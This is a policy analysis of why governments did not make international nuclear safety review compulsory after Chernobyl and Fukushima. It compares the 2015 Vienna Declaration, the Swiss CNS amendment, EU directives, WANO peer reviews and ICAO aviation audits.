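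European and American regulators also disagreed about engineering. European regulators had for years made owners keep upgrading their plants, which Hibbs says was affordable because electricity companies there were regulated monopolies. American regulators preferred cheaper, less intrusive measures and maintained that these worked. Workers can take portable equipment wherever something has failed, including places no designer thought of, but they have to move and connect it during a disaster, while a pump in a bunker is already in place. It isn't obvious that $220 million per reactor buys seven times as much safety as $30 million. But the two approaches do differ on the Swiss objective, since spare generators help prevent a meltdown but do little to contain one.

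**Slow ratification.** Diplomats told Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, that opponents argued an amendment would spend years in national parliaments, defeating the aim of improving safety quickly. There was a precedent for such a delay. In 2005 the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which deals with theft and sabotage, adopted an amendment that had still not taken effect when Hibbs wrote ten years later. It took effect in 2016. In the United States, any amendment would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

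The argument explains why the members needed something faster than an amendment, but not why they couldn't adopt both a declaration that applied at once and an amendment that would replace it once enough parliaments had agreed. A government that objected to adopting both must have had another reason, such as not wanting the obligation.

Because an amendment binds only the members that ratify it, the Swiss amendment would have split the CNS's members into two groups with different duties. A senior State Department official said it would "fundamentally damage" the CNS and compared it to dropping a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen, according to Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*. The comparison had some merit because negotiators had deliberately kept detailed standards out of the CNS in 1994. The official added that anyone who wanted a new car should go and buy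 one, but the United States was not offering to negotiate a new treaty.

A related objection was that a harsher treaty might discourage governments already reluctant to submit fully to peer review. The risk was real, since any member can leave the CNS on one year's notice and some were already neglecting the reviews. But a government that did not want the new paragraph could have declined to ratify it and kept its existing duties, so it would have had little reason to leave.

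The supporters also feared a division, but they thought one already existed. In July 2014 the European Union had made a similar objective binding on its own members, so European plants were under stricter law than plants elsewhere. An amendment that the United States refused to ratify would only have made the existing gap more visible.

Some countries argued, correctly, that the technical meaning of a duty to upgrade was unclear. The members would have had to settle it after adopting the amendment, which worried the companies that sell reactors. Hibbs explains that the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a core catcher outside the reactor vessel, while the American-designed Westinghouse AP1000 keeps molten fuel inside the vessel by cooling it there. If the members had later decided that only a core catcher met the objective, the AP1000 would have violated the treaty. Vendors pressed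 their governments to prevent any rule that singled out their own design or favoured a competitor's. Hibbs says only that this may have affected how governments responded. It can't have been the main reason for opposing the amendment, because Russia opposed it even though its newer design had a core catcher.

A European diplomat told Dahl that the amendment was "a matter of national sovereignty" for its opponents, who included Canada. That objection was weaker than in 1986 or 2011, because the amendment would have sent no inspectors and would have let each national regulator decide how to meet the objective.

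Russia gave no public explanation for opposing the amendment. Hibbs writes that soon after Fukushima it had joined Switzerland in proposing compulsory peer reviews and safety standards, which makes its later opposition surprising. Russia exported more reactors than any other country and was still running Chernobyl-type reactors at home. A rule for new plants would not have hurt its exports, but extending the rule to existing plants could have been very expensive. In October 2014 the Russian envoy, Oleg Postnikov, praised his American counterpart, Eliot Kang, after the Americans had argued against the amendment. Relations between their countries were then at their worst since the Cold War because of Ukraine.

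### Why the supporters did not force a vote

Article 32 of the CNS requires members to try for consensus but allows a vote at the conference if they fail. The participants in Grossi's working group gave up the option of a vote when they took the view that the conference should proceed by consensus. The IAEA's report describes this as consistent with the CNS, which is only partly right because it leaves out the vote.

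The change to consensus meant that one government could block the amendment, whereas in a vote the opponents would have needed about 26 of the 77 members to vote against, abstain or stay away. The United States and Russia no longer had to persuade anybody, so they had less reason to offer a compromise within the treaty.

The supporters would have struggled to win a vote in any case. The EU's 28 countries, Switzerland and Norway had 30 votes, so they needed about 22 more. Countries without reactors would have had nothing to pay and might have cast most of those votes. But an official who had organised the October talks told Bloomberg that the Americans and Russians might find it harder to come up with something better than to find enough votes against the amendment.

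Even if the amendment had passed, European countries would have ratified a duty that EU or national law already gave them, while the countries outside Europe with the most old reactors would have stayed out. Wanner made this argument in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. He said the consent of the United States, China and India was essential and that forcing a vote would have been "counterproductive". In October, diplomats had told Bloomberg that China and India gave the initiative some support, because they were building new reactors and had fewer old ones to refit. The two countries may have liked the aim but not the treaty change.

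The Europeans had been united in April but were less united about how far to push. In October Dahl described their support as tentative. European nuclear companies, like the American ones, worried that governments would not recognise the differences between old and new designs. On 20 January 2015 the Council of the European Union circulated a draft decision authorising the European Commission to take part in the negotiations, to ensure that any amendment was compatible with EU law. By the end of the month, European diplomats were drafting a compromise that would impose no new obligations. "The European Union simply blinked," said Henry Sokolski, who ran an American non-proliferation think tank.

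EU governments could easily drop the amendment because they had already protected themselves as far as they could by law. Their own rules would stay in force without it, and a declaration might spread some of those rules to other countries. The Commission told Bloomberg that it wanted to "export internationally the principle of the new EU legislation on nuclear safety". A binding amendment would have done that better, but only in countries that ratified it.

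### One day in February

The conference finished on its first day, 9 February 2015, though ENSI had expected it to last until 13 February. Seventy countries and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, attended. They elected Grossi president and agreed to proceed by consensus. He told them that the working group had found consensus on the Swiss text impossible, and that a "two tiered, two speed" system would be "a clear loss". He then presented the Declaration and said that all sides had made concessions on it. The members adopted it without a vote.

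The proposed amendment and the Declaration compare as follows:

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A treaty duty for members that ratify | Principles to guide members "as appropriate" |
| New plants | "Shall be designed and constructed" to meet the objectives | "Are to be designed, sited, and constructed, consistent with" the objective |
| Releases after an accident | Avoid those that cause long-term contamination off site | Mitigate those; avoid early releases and any large enough to need long-term protective measures |
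| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied" to find and make "appropriate" improvements | Regular safety assessments; "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner" |
| National rules | Nothing specific | To "take into account" the relevant IAEA safety standards |
| Reporting | No new duty | Members should cover the principles in their national reports |

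For new plants, the Declaration is arguably the better text. Unlike the Swiss amendment, it covers early releases, which are dangerous because they reach people before the authorities can move them. It also covers the choice of site, which mattered at Fukushima. The Declaration replaces "avoiding" with "mitigating" for releases that cause long-term contamination, but this probably makes little practical difference because it keeps "avoiding" for releases large enough to need long-term measures, such as keeping people out of their homes.

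For old plants, the Declaration is weaker than the amendment and in one respect weaker than the treaty as it stood. Since 1996, Article 6 of the CNS has required members to ensure that operators urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements" when a plant needs them. The Declaration's "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements only have to be "timely", and the principle isn't binding. But under the Declaration, improvements should be "oriented" towards the objective for new plants, whereas Article 6 does not define a safety level to aim for. A regulator can now ask how close an old reactor could get to the safety of a new one, though the owner can still answer that going further would not be reasonably practicable.

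That answer suited the United States because its operators could keep declining equipment that regulators thought too expensive, and its diplomats could say that the country followed the principles. Bloomberg's account of the conference, *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, concluded that the Declaration fell short of the Swiss goal of requiring back-up systems to contain contamination. This overstates the Swiss request, since the amendment named no equipment, but back-up systems would have been an obvious way for an old plant to comply.

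### A success or a setback

The next day, the Swiss and French regulators gave almost opposite verdicts. Wanner called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide and a success for Switzerland". He argued that the principles did not differ much from the original amendment and were in part "even more specific". Every member had accepted them and could apply them without waiting for parliaments. The French regulator, ASN, complained in its press release *Diplomatic Conference of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2015) that the conference had produced only "a non-binding political statement" that did not live up to the issues raised by Fukushima. It warned of "a two-tier nuclear safety in the world", almost the same phrase Grossi had used against the amendment.

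Bloomberg quoted Wanner as admitting that, without the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's own English version, he says the goal would not have been achieved without their consent. The ENSI version is more likely to be right, because it fits the rest of his statement, where he explains why he accepted a text that those countries could support.

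Wanner was judging the Declaration's content, while ASN was judging its legal force. ASN was right that no government had a new legal duty on 10 February. Wanner was right about new plants but too generous about old ones, where the Swiss had wanted the biggest change. He had lobbied for the amendment for over a year, so he also had reason to present the outcome well. Germany's environment ministry took a middle position, calling the Declaration "a step in the right direction". Countries could now refit their plants in line with it, but whether they did so was "the sovereign decision of the respective state party", according to the ministry's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted*.

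Kang, the American envoy, called the Declaration a political commitment that would "reinvigorate" the treaty's principles. Grossi told reporters that he had concentrated on what was achievable at the time.

### What the Declaration changed

The members asked the IAEA to pass the Declaration to its safety standards committees, which would incorporate the technical points "as appropriate". The request probably had little effect. The IAEA was already revising its standards after Fukushima, and Grossi told the conference that the Board would approve "key nuclear safety documents" within weeks. Under the Declaration, national rules should also take account of IAEA standards, but neither this nor the request obliges a government to change a plant.

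In Europe, national rules changed before the Declaration or independently of it. The EU's directive dated from July 2014, Swiss law already had similar requirements, and Sweden's regulator announced in January 2015 that it would raise requirements for all its reactors. Elsewhere, Gulf News' *UAE showcases nuclear safety progress at international review meeting* reports that the United Arab Emirates told the 2026 review meeting it had implemented the Declaration's principles. But all four of its power reactors started up after 2015, and the principle for new plants is easiest to meet in a modern design. Stronger evidence of the Declaration's influence would be a country outside Europe making a costly upgrade to an old reactor that it would not otherwise have made. Even if a regulator cited the Declaration, that would be weak proof, because it could have been making the same decision anyway.

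The members had most control over their own review meetings. They agreed to report on the principles from the 2017 meeting onwards, with an overview of the upgrades planned for existing plants. The 2017 meeting would also review the technical criteria each country used to put the principles into its rules. France published its report in August 2016, and Georg Schwarz, deputy head of ENSI, was a vice-chairman of the meeting, according to ASN. Switzerland was therefore well placed to keep the principles under discussion. Delegates discussed safety concerns about ageing plants, World Nuclear News reported.

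This added to the second level of obligation. Before 2015, officials questioning another country's report could ask whether an old plant met that country's own rules. Afterwards they could also ask how the country was trying to prevent long-term contamination, and point to a text its government had accepted. But questions had not always been enough. At the 2008 meeting, the last before Fukushima, other members urged Japan to review how safe its reactors were against earthquakes, according to documents Bloomberg obtained under American freedom of information law.

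At the delayed meeting of 2023, the members reaffirmed the principles. In April 2026 they recalled this and stated that national reports "confirmed continued alignment with these principles", according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). The report names no country or plant and gives no example of an upgrade. A country that had done nothing about its old reactors could have agreed to that statement.

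The 2026 meeting also showed the limits of a commitment that depends on reporting. Thirteen of the 98 members sent no report, although none of the thirteen runs a nuclear power plant. China, which does, sent its report late. Governments answered all but 79 of the 5,481 written questions. But only 12 countries had published their reports on the IAEA's website when the meeting opened, so outsiders had few ways to check the claim of "continued alignment".

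The president recommended five subjects for the next round of reports: staffing, extreme weather, artificial intelligence, emergency planning during disasters and wars, and supply chains. Extreme weather comes closest to the Swiss proposal, because it involves reassessing old plants as well as new ones. None of the five is about limiting releases from reactors built before the Declaration. The members will next review each other's reports in April 2029.

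## Where safety review did become compulsory

In July 2014, seven months before the members of the CNS settled for the Vienna Declaration, the European Union wrote a very similar safety objective into binding law. The law also required EU governments to invite foreign reviewers. Nuclear operators had already agreed to review one another's plants, and governments had accepted compulsory audits of how they regulate airlines. These measures all went further than the IAEA's proposals, but none gave foreign governments a right to inspect the safety of a power reactor.

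### The stress tests of 2011–12

Two weeks after the tsunami, European leaders called for safety checks of every nuclear plant in the EU. The checks were voluntary and used common criteria, according to EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2011). All 14 member states with operating plants took part. Lithuania, which was dismantling its plant, also took part, as did Switzerland, Ukraine and Croatia.

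According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive amending Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2013), operators assessed how well their plants would withstand extreme natural events that disabled safety functions. National regulators then wrote reports, which experts from across Europe reviewed from January to April 2012.

The EU stress tests found that operators at four reactors in two countries would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power or cooling, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2012)571* (2012). Ten reactors had no earthquake sensors on site. Almost every plant needed improvements, and some countries did not apply all the IAEA's safety standards, according to *Nuclear stress tests*, a summary by ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute. No national regulator thought a plant should close. The EU's energy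 commissioner put the cost of the improvements at up to €25 billion, according to Casert's *Report says EU nuclear plants need better safety* (2012), or about €170 million for each of the 145 reactors in Casert's count.

Some national regulators disliked how the Commission had drawn its conclusions, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests show room for EU improvement*. They had agreed to review each other, but this didn't mean accepting the Commission as a judge.

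Every government with nuclear plants joined the reviews voluntarily, but a legal duty might have helped to get the resulting improvements finished. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2022) found that countries had carried out most of their planned improvements on time, but that several had not finished ten years after the Fukushima accident. The unfinished work included emergency power supplies and measures to keep containment buildings intact, which were among the main lessons of the accident.

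### The 2009 and 2014 directives

The EU could make nuclear safety rules binding because it already had a treaty, a legislature and a court. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 let the Community set basic standards for radiation protection, but until 2009 the Community's only general texts on reactor safety were two non-binding resolutions. The change began when the Community sought to join the CNS, and the Commission and the member states disagreed about how much of that convention fell within the Community's powers. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled that nuclear safety was closely tied to radiation protection, so the Community could legislate on both. Under Article 31 of the Euratom Treaty, the Council of ministers can pass such rules by a qualified majority, so one government cannot block them, whereas it could at the IAEA's Board.

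The first result was *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom*, which the Council of the European Union adopted in 2009 and strengthened in July 2014. A directive requires each member state to reach a result and to write the details into its own law. Germany, for example, had to add the new safety objective and the new reviews to its Atomic Energy Act, according to the German Environment Ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*.

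The 2014 objective, like the one in the Vienna Declaration, is to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early or large releases. The large releases it covers are those requiring protective measures "that could not be limited in area or time", such as evacuating a region indefinitely. Plants first licensed for construction after 14 August 2014 must be built and run with this objective. For older plants, it is "a reference" for timely "reasonably practicable safety improvements".

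The binding rule is therefore almost as flexible for old plants as the Vienna Declaration. Since most of the EU's reactors are old, the rule only partly reaches the fourth level of obligation. According to EUbusiness, the official reason for this approach is that fixed technical requirements would soon become obsolete and might discourage further improvement. The European Parliament had asked for binding standards that reflected the best current practice. The Commission had proposed a milder step, having member states jointly write EU-wide technical guidelines, but the final directive has no such mechanism.

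The rules on procedure are firmer. Operators must reassess every plant at least once every ten years, using the objective as a reference. Governments must also accept reviews from outside:

1. At least every ten years, a state must assess its own nuclear regulator and laws, and invite an international team to review them.
2. At least every six years, member states must assess their installations on one shared safety topic and invite the other members to review the results.
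3. After an accident that calls for protective measures outside the plant, the state must invite an international review "without undue delay". No state had needed to by 2022.

The EU's regulators agreed to meet the ten-yearly duty through the IAEA's IRRS missions, which in effect made the missions compulsory. By March 2022, all 27 member states had hosted one, including Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta, which have no nuclear plants and would otherwise have had little reason to hurry. This is the best evidence that the duty changed what governments did, though the Commission also helped pay for the missions.

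IRRS teams also brought in the IAEA's standards indirectly. A "recommendation" from a team means that the country does not meet one of the IAEA's requirements. According to the European Commission, 28 missions to EU countries between 2015 and 2019 produced 405 recommendations. Follow-up teams found that countries had dealt with about 86% of recommendations and suggestions. However, a government must invite reviewers only to "relevant segments" of its system, and it chooses which segments those are. The 2009 directive describes such reviews as advice from peers "rather than control or judgement".

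### What the topical reviews found

In a topical peer review, the EU's term for a review on a shared topic, operators first assess themselves and the national regulator writes a report. Experts from other countries and members of the public then send written questions, and the experts meet to agree on findings. The directive requires "appropriate follow-up measures" but does not specify who decides what is appropriate. In practice, each country publishes and updates an action plan, and ENSREG reports on progress.

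The first review, from 2016 to 2018, covered how countries manage ageing in reactors. Nineteen countries took part, three of them outside the EU, and answered more than 2,300 questions, according to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*. The reviewers found no major deficiencies at power plants but asked for improvements, including better checks on buried pipes. Countries published their plans by September 2019, and ENSREG reported on the results in November 2021. Most member states without reactors did not take part, although the directive provides for all members to review each other.

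The second review, from 2021 to 2025, covered fire. Reviewers identified 54 areas for improvement in the 22 countries that took part, and this time they visited some sites, including research reactors. Britain joined voluntarily after leaving the EU, according to *Second Topical Peer Review on fire safety published* (2023), a notice by the British regulator, ONR. Like the stress tests, this suggests that governments with established regulators will often accept such reviews without a legal duty to do so.

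The most troubling result was the wide variation in operators' estimates of how much fire contributes to the risk of core damage. *Topical Peer Review II on Fire Protection* (Becker, 2025) reports that fire's share ranged from 1% to 60%, with large differences even between similar reactors. Some plants may be much more vulnerable to fire than others, or the operators may have used different assumptions. The national reports did not contain enough information for the reviewers to tell which.

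Becker, a nuclear expert working for a network of non-governmental organisations, also questioned governments. Bulgaria told her network that internal fires accounted for 8% of the core damage risk at its Kozloduy plant, but it did not answer questions about how much radiation a serious fire could release. The reviewers singled out only one weakness in Bulgaria, the age of its fire detectors. Bulgaria had reported this itself and planned to replace the detectors by 2027. A review that starts from a country's own report tends to find what the country already knows. The third round, from 2027 to 2031, has no topic yet.

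### How the EU enforces the rules

If a member state fails to put a directive into national law, the Commission sends a formal notice and then a final warning, called a reasoned opinion. After that it can take the state to the Court of Justice, which can fine a state that ignores its judgment.

Belgium missed the 15 August 2017 deadline for the new nuclear rules. The European Commission sent it a formal notice that December and a reasoned opinion in June 2018, and sent formal notices to Poland and Spain on the same day as the opinion (*June infringements package*, 2018). The process is slow, and the Commission did not refer Portugal to the Court over a related directive on radiation protection until April 2022, more than four years after that directive's deadline (Agence Europe, 2022).

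All these cases were about missing legislation, which the Commission can check by reading a country's statutes. It would be much harder to prove that a regulator had wrongly accepted an owner's excuse for not upgrading a reactor, because the Commission would have to argue about engineering with the body that knows the plant best. The European Court of Auditors noted in *Commission met its nuclear safety responsibilities under Euratom Treaty* (2020) that nuclear safety remains mainly a national responsibility.

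### Reviews by other operators

The companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, in response to Chernobyl. In 1991 it began a pilot programme of voluntary reviews, in which staff from other companies examine a plant. WANO later required its members to host these reviews, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and has carried out more than 500, at nearly every operating plant.

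After Fukushima, WANO moved to reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up at two years, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. This is a much larger programme than the IAEA's. The EU had 58 nuclear plant sites in 2012, according to the European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), so a four-year cycle means about 15 reviews a year in the EU alone. Amano had wanted about 15 a year for the whole world.

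Operators accepted the duty because an accident at one company's plant can ruin the others. After an accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and German companies lost plants through no fault of their own. Electricity companies in different countries also rarely compete for customers, so they risk little by showing each other their faults.

WANO influences plants mainly through the chief executives of the companies that run them. After each review, WANO sends the chief executive a confidential numerical score, its head told EPRI Journal (2017), the magazine of an American electricity research institute. The score rates the plant's safety against the rest of the industry worldwide, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). WANO also monitors plants between reviews and uses their performance to decide how closely to work with them, according to its *Overview of services*.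 An executive who learns that a plant ranks near the bottom may well act on it, particularly if executives at other companies have a stake in the result.

Confidentiality makes control room staff more likely to admit to shortcuts, because their words won't appear in a newspaper or a licensing dispute. But it also means a neighbouring government cannot find out whether a plant scored badly, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews are any good. After Fukushima, some people in the industry complained that WANO's regional centres did not all work to the same standard, and its London office began overseeing them.

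An operator that refused a review would presumably risk its WANO membership, and with it access to the industry's shared experience, but it would keep its national licence. WANO therefore depends on companies valuing their standing with each other, and those that value it least may be the most likely to resist.

### Audits of aviation regulators

Aviation had binding international rules long before it had compulsory audits. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that writes safety standards for airlines, aircraft and crews. Each state is responsible for applying these standards to its own airlines, much as each state is responsible for its own reactors. At ICAO's 1992 Assembly, governments expressed widespread concern that some states were unable to apply the standards, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme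 (USOAP)*, a reference article on the audits.

The same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether the aviation regulators of countries whose airlines flew to the United States met ICAO's standards. It did not inspect the airlines themselves. If a regulator failed, its country's airlines could not add flights to the United States. Few airlines with international ambitions can ignore the American market, so the restriction gave the FAA a kind of leverage that Blix's 1986 comparison with aviation had left out.

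ICAO first set up a more modest oversight programme of its own. In 1997 the heads of the world's aviation authorities met to discuss how to strengthen it, and in 1998 the Assembly approved and funded regular, mandatory audits of every member state, according to ICAO. The audits began in January 1999. The American assessments probably made them easier to accept, because governments that the United States was already assessing had less to lose from a common audit whose rules they had a say in. FlightGlobal reported that members agreed to use the results only for safety, so that no one could exploit them for commercial gain.

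The audits at first covered crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, but in 2005 ICAO extended them to all its safety-related standards. It then carried out about 40 a year, and every state had to host at least one by the end of 2010, according to ICAO. The programme completed more than 450 audits in its first two decades. Nuclear safety has never had a comparable audit programme.

ICAO can insist on an audit but cannot ground an airline, so the audits gave it what Warwick, reporting on the 1998 Assembly, called its first "enforcement" powers only in a narrow sense. Other governments impose the penalties. In May 2021, for example, the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation regulator. Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but could not add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats under their own names on their Mexican partners' flights. The restrictions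 lasted until September 2023, when the FAA decided that Mexico met the standards again.

The method has weaknesses. The audits examine a government's oversight, so a country can pass while one of its airlines skimps on safety. A country with no international airline loses little by failing. The pressure also works mostly in one direction, because Mexico would find it very hard to shut out American airlines if it had doubts about the FAA.

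### Exclusion and its limits

The regimes differ most in what happens to a member that refuses a review or does badly in one.

| | European Union | WANO | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of review | National regulators; installations, on one topic at a time | Plants and the companies that run them | National aviation regulators |
| Who can exclude a refuser | Nobody, once a state has joined; the Commission can sue | WANO, presumably by ending membership | Any government that receives the country's flights |
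| Who sees the results | The public | The operator and WANO | Governments, and the public in summary |
| Cost of a bad finding | A published action plan | A poor score and closer attention from WANO | Possible loss of new routes |

Exclusion has also worked for the EU, but only with countries trying to join. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed old Soviet-designed reactors to gain membership. The EU cannot expel a member, so it has to rely on lawsuits and publicity. Publicity works better there than under the CNS because all 22 countries' reports and answers from the fire review are online (ENSREG, *Country specific reports TPR II*), so anyone can see which questions a government left unanswered.

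The obvious way to copy aviation would be to refuse to trade with countries whose reactors fall short. Senator Graham's 1994 proposal would have cut off exports of nuclear technology. Governments could also refuse to buy electricity, as Lithuania did in November 2020, when it stopped buying power from Belarus as a new Russian-built reactor started up at Astravets, about 50 km from Vilnius. Belarus had already agreed to assess the plant with the EU's stress test method, but Lithuania still considered it unsafe. Belarus lost a customer, but it could use the electricity at home in place of Russian gas, and in 2023 it started a second reactor at Astravets.

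## Why two major accidents did not produce compulsory review

Diplomats and lawyers have given several reasons why governments refused compulsory safety review after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Each sounds convincing for the negotiation it was meant to explain, but it must also fit the other negotiations and the regimes where review did become compulsory. In the table, level 1 is a duty to give notice of an accident, level 2 to report on safety, level 3 to admit outside reviewers, and level 4 to meet a set standard.

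| Case | Time from accident to agreement | Level sought | Level obtained | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | 5 months | 1, for all accidents | 1, without weapons and with a vague trigger | United States, over weapons |
| Austrian and West German proposals, 1986 | 7 months, to an expert group that rejected mandatory rules | 3 and 4 | None | United States, France, Britain, Spain |
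| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 8 years | 4, and for some governments 3 | 2, plus general duties | Most countries with reactors, including the United States |
| IAEA Action Plan, 2011 | 6 months | 3, by advance consent | Nothing binding | China, India, Pakistan and the United States; accounts differ on Russia |
| Vienna Declaration, 2015 | 3 years 11 months | 4, without figures | Nothing binding; more to cover in reports | United States, Russia, Canada |
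| EU directive, 2014 | 3 years 4 months | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4, both in part | No government could block it alone |
| WANO reviews | 3 years to WANO's founding; compulsory later | 3 | 3, for operators | None decisive |
| ICAO audits, 1998 | No single accident | 3 | 3 | None decisive |

### Sovereignty

After Chernobyl, the US ambassador to the IAEA said that setting safety standards and inspecting plants were "jealously guarded national prerogatives" in most countries, according to GAO. Consistent with this, governments resisted more as the proposed obligations grew stronger. They accepted duties to notify and report but refused inspectors and detailed standards.

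But many of the same governments let safeguards inspectors into their nuclear plants, and in 1998 they agreed to let auditors examine their aviation regulators. In a volume from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) and the IAEA, written for Chernobyl's twentieth anniversary, the German nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer described another exception, which is that almost every country has based its laws for transporting radioactive material and limiting radiation doses on international rules. He thought governments guarded their control over reactor safety more closely because reactors supply much of their electricity and demonstrate their technical ability to the world.

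Even this narrower explanation fits poorly with governments that changed their minds, because a constant attachment to sovereignty can't explain the changes. France rejected international regulation on principle in 1986 and wanted more of it in 2011. Germany pressed for mandatory standards after Chernobyl but had dropped them by 1993. According to Hibbs, Russia proposed compulsory reviews soon after Fukushima, yet it later opposed the Swiss amendment. Opponents of that amendment cited sovereignty even though it involved no inspectors. Governments were probably sincere about sovereignty, but they invoked it most when a rule would also have burdened them.

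### The cost of upgrading old plants

If backfitting costs were the main obstacle, countries with old reactors should have opposed standards for existing plants and cared much less about standards for new ones. The dispute over the Swiss amendment followed this pattern closely. According to Hibbs, American experts acknowledged that many older units might have to close if the CNS compelled major changes. France supported the amendment even though many of its 58 reactors were old, but French operators were already paying for most of the work. China and India, which had fewer old plants, gave the proposal some support. EU governments accepted a binding objective only after softening it for old plants.

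Cost does little to explain why governments refused to admit reviewers. The IAEA's OSART missions only give advice, which a plant's owner can decline to follow, yet China and India resisted making them compulsory in 2011. In 1987 the IAEA added only $180,000 to its budget for nine missions. According to GAO, the State Department expected a full inspection system to cost more than safeguards, on which the Agency spent $38 million in 1986. Even several times that amount would have been a small fraction of the roughly €10 billion that French operators planned to spend after Fukushima. A government might worry that published advice would lead the public to demand expensive work, but the reports could have stayed confidential.

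### Decisions by consensus

The IAEA's Statute allows its governing bodies to decide most questions by majority vote, but they customarily seek consensus. Consensus lets a single reluctant government weaken a text, as happened to the notification treaty in 1986 and Amano's plan in 2011. It was no easier to reach in 2011 than in 1986. *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay 2012), a study of the IAEA by a former Australian diplomat, found that divisions between developed and developing countries had eroded the cooperative "spirit of Vienna" in the agency's governing bodies.

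The EU's Council can pass nuclear rules by qualified majority, which seems to confirm the explanation, but EU law, unlike a treaty, also binds the governments that lose the vote. Majority voting on the international texts would have made them stronger but left the main opponents outside them. If the supporters of the Swiss amendment had won a vote, the United States could still have declined to ratify. Wanner, the Swiss regulator, told World Nuclear News that "too many countries" would have been unable to ratify "for domestic reasons". A majority on the IAEA's Board could have kept the random reviews in the 2011 plan, but under the Statute a state still has to request a review of its own plants.

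Pelzer offers a related rule that the more countries take part in a negotiation, the vaguer the result is likely to be. This fits the contrast between the EU and the 62 states that negotiated the notification treaty, but not civil aviation, where nearly every country accepted mandatory audits.

### Blaming another country

After Chernobyl, American and French delegates could blame the accident on Soviet reactor design and Soviet operators. Fukushima should have been harder to dismiss, because the reactors that failed were of American design, in a rich democracy with a long nuclear record, and the United States was running 23 reactors with the same type of containment. Yet American opposition to compulsory review did not soften in 2011, which suggests that belief in a foreign fault was not the main obstacle.

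After Fukushima, the belief that only foreign reactors are dangerous may have been based on culture rather than design. The chairman of the Japanese parliament's inquiry blamed habits ingrained in Japanese society, which gave foreign regulators an easy way to set the accident apart from their own practice. But a government that holds this belief has good reason to want binding rules, because they would require little of it and would force others to improve. Complacency can therefore explain why some governments felt no urgency, but not why they worked against the proposals.

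### The fear of a low standard

The United States warned for years that negotiators would settle on the lowest common denominator. Pelzer partly shared this worry and wrote that any treaty aiming at worldwide membership should be examined closely for substance. The vague trigger in the notification treaty is good evidence for his concern.

The Swiss amendment tested the American version of the argument. It set a demanding objective, and the United States then objected that it was too demanding for old plants. A government really worried about a low standard should have welcomed the amendment, or at least tried to write something equally strict. The EU's experience also counts against the argument. Its directive sets a minimum and lets members go further, and Sweden announced tougher requirements for its reactors six months after the directive passed.

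It was reasonable to predict that a global minimum would be low, but there is much less support for the prediction that a low minimum would lead stricter countries to weaken their rules.

### Who could make refusal expensive

Nearly all the regimes with compulsory review can penalize refusal. Airlines can lose new routes, and operators can lose their standing in WANO. Countries that wanted to join the EU had to close reactors that the EU thought unsafe. None of the failed nuclear proposals included a comparable penalty, so this explanation fits more rows of the table than any other. The IRRS missions inside the EU fit it less well, because all 27 members hosted them although the EU cannot expel anyone. The threat of a lawsuit and a habit of obeying EU law were apparently enough there.

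According to GAO, IAEA members discussed milder pressure after Chernobyl. One idea was to require states to receive an OSART team whenever the Agency asked, and another was to have them promise to invite one at fixed intervals. A third was for the Agency's staff to tell the Board whenever a plant ignored a team's advice, which would have caused its government some embarrassment. The members did not make any of these ideas compulsory.

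The absence of penalties explains little about why states refused, because governments also design the penalties, and some government has to want them. The United States had leverage in nuclear matters, through its exports and its aid to Eastern Europe, but it opposed compulsory standards. Austria and Ireland wanted them but had nothing to withhold. In aviation and EU enlargement, by contrast, the side that wanted stricter safety controlled something the other side needed.

 

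### Claims for the damage from Chernobyl

Neighbouring countries would have had more leverage if a country with a dangerous reactor expected to pay for damage abroad. After Chernobyl, many people tried to make the Soviet Union pay, and Malone's 1987 legal study, *The Chernobyl Accident*, lists their claims. The European Parliament called for compensation for farmers, and the West German government demanded it. An Italian farmer sued for $730 in an Italian court. The state of Oregon said it would send Moscow a bill of $73,000 for radiation tests. British ministers considered a claim but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might then claim against Britain for acid rain.

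The lawyers relied mainly on the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged forests in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. The tribunal awarded money only for material damage, not for the intrusion itself. A second precedent was the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters.

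Malone concluded that the Soviet Union was certainly responsible under international law but that enforcement was "virtually impossible". Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* saw crucial differences between Chernobyl and the older cases, and thought the prospects of recovering damages were slim. The disagreement hardly mattered in practice, because the Soviet Union had no arbitration agreement with the countries under its fallout like the treaty Canada and the United States had signed for the smelter dispute. Victims abroad therefore had to rely on their own governments.

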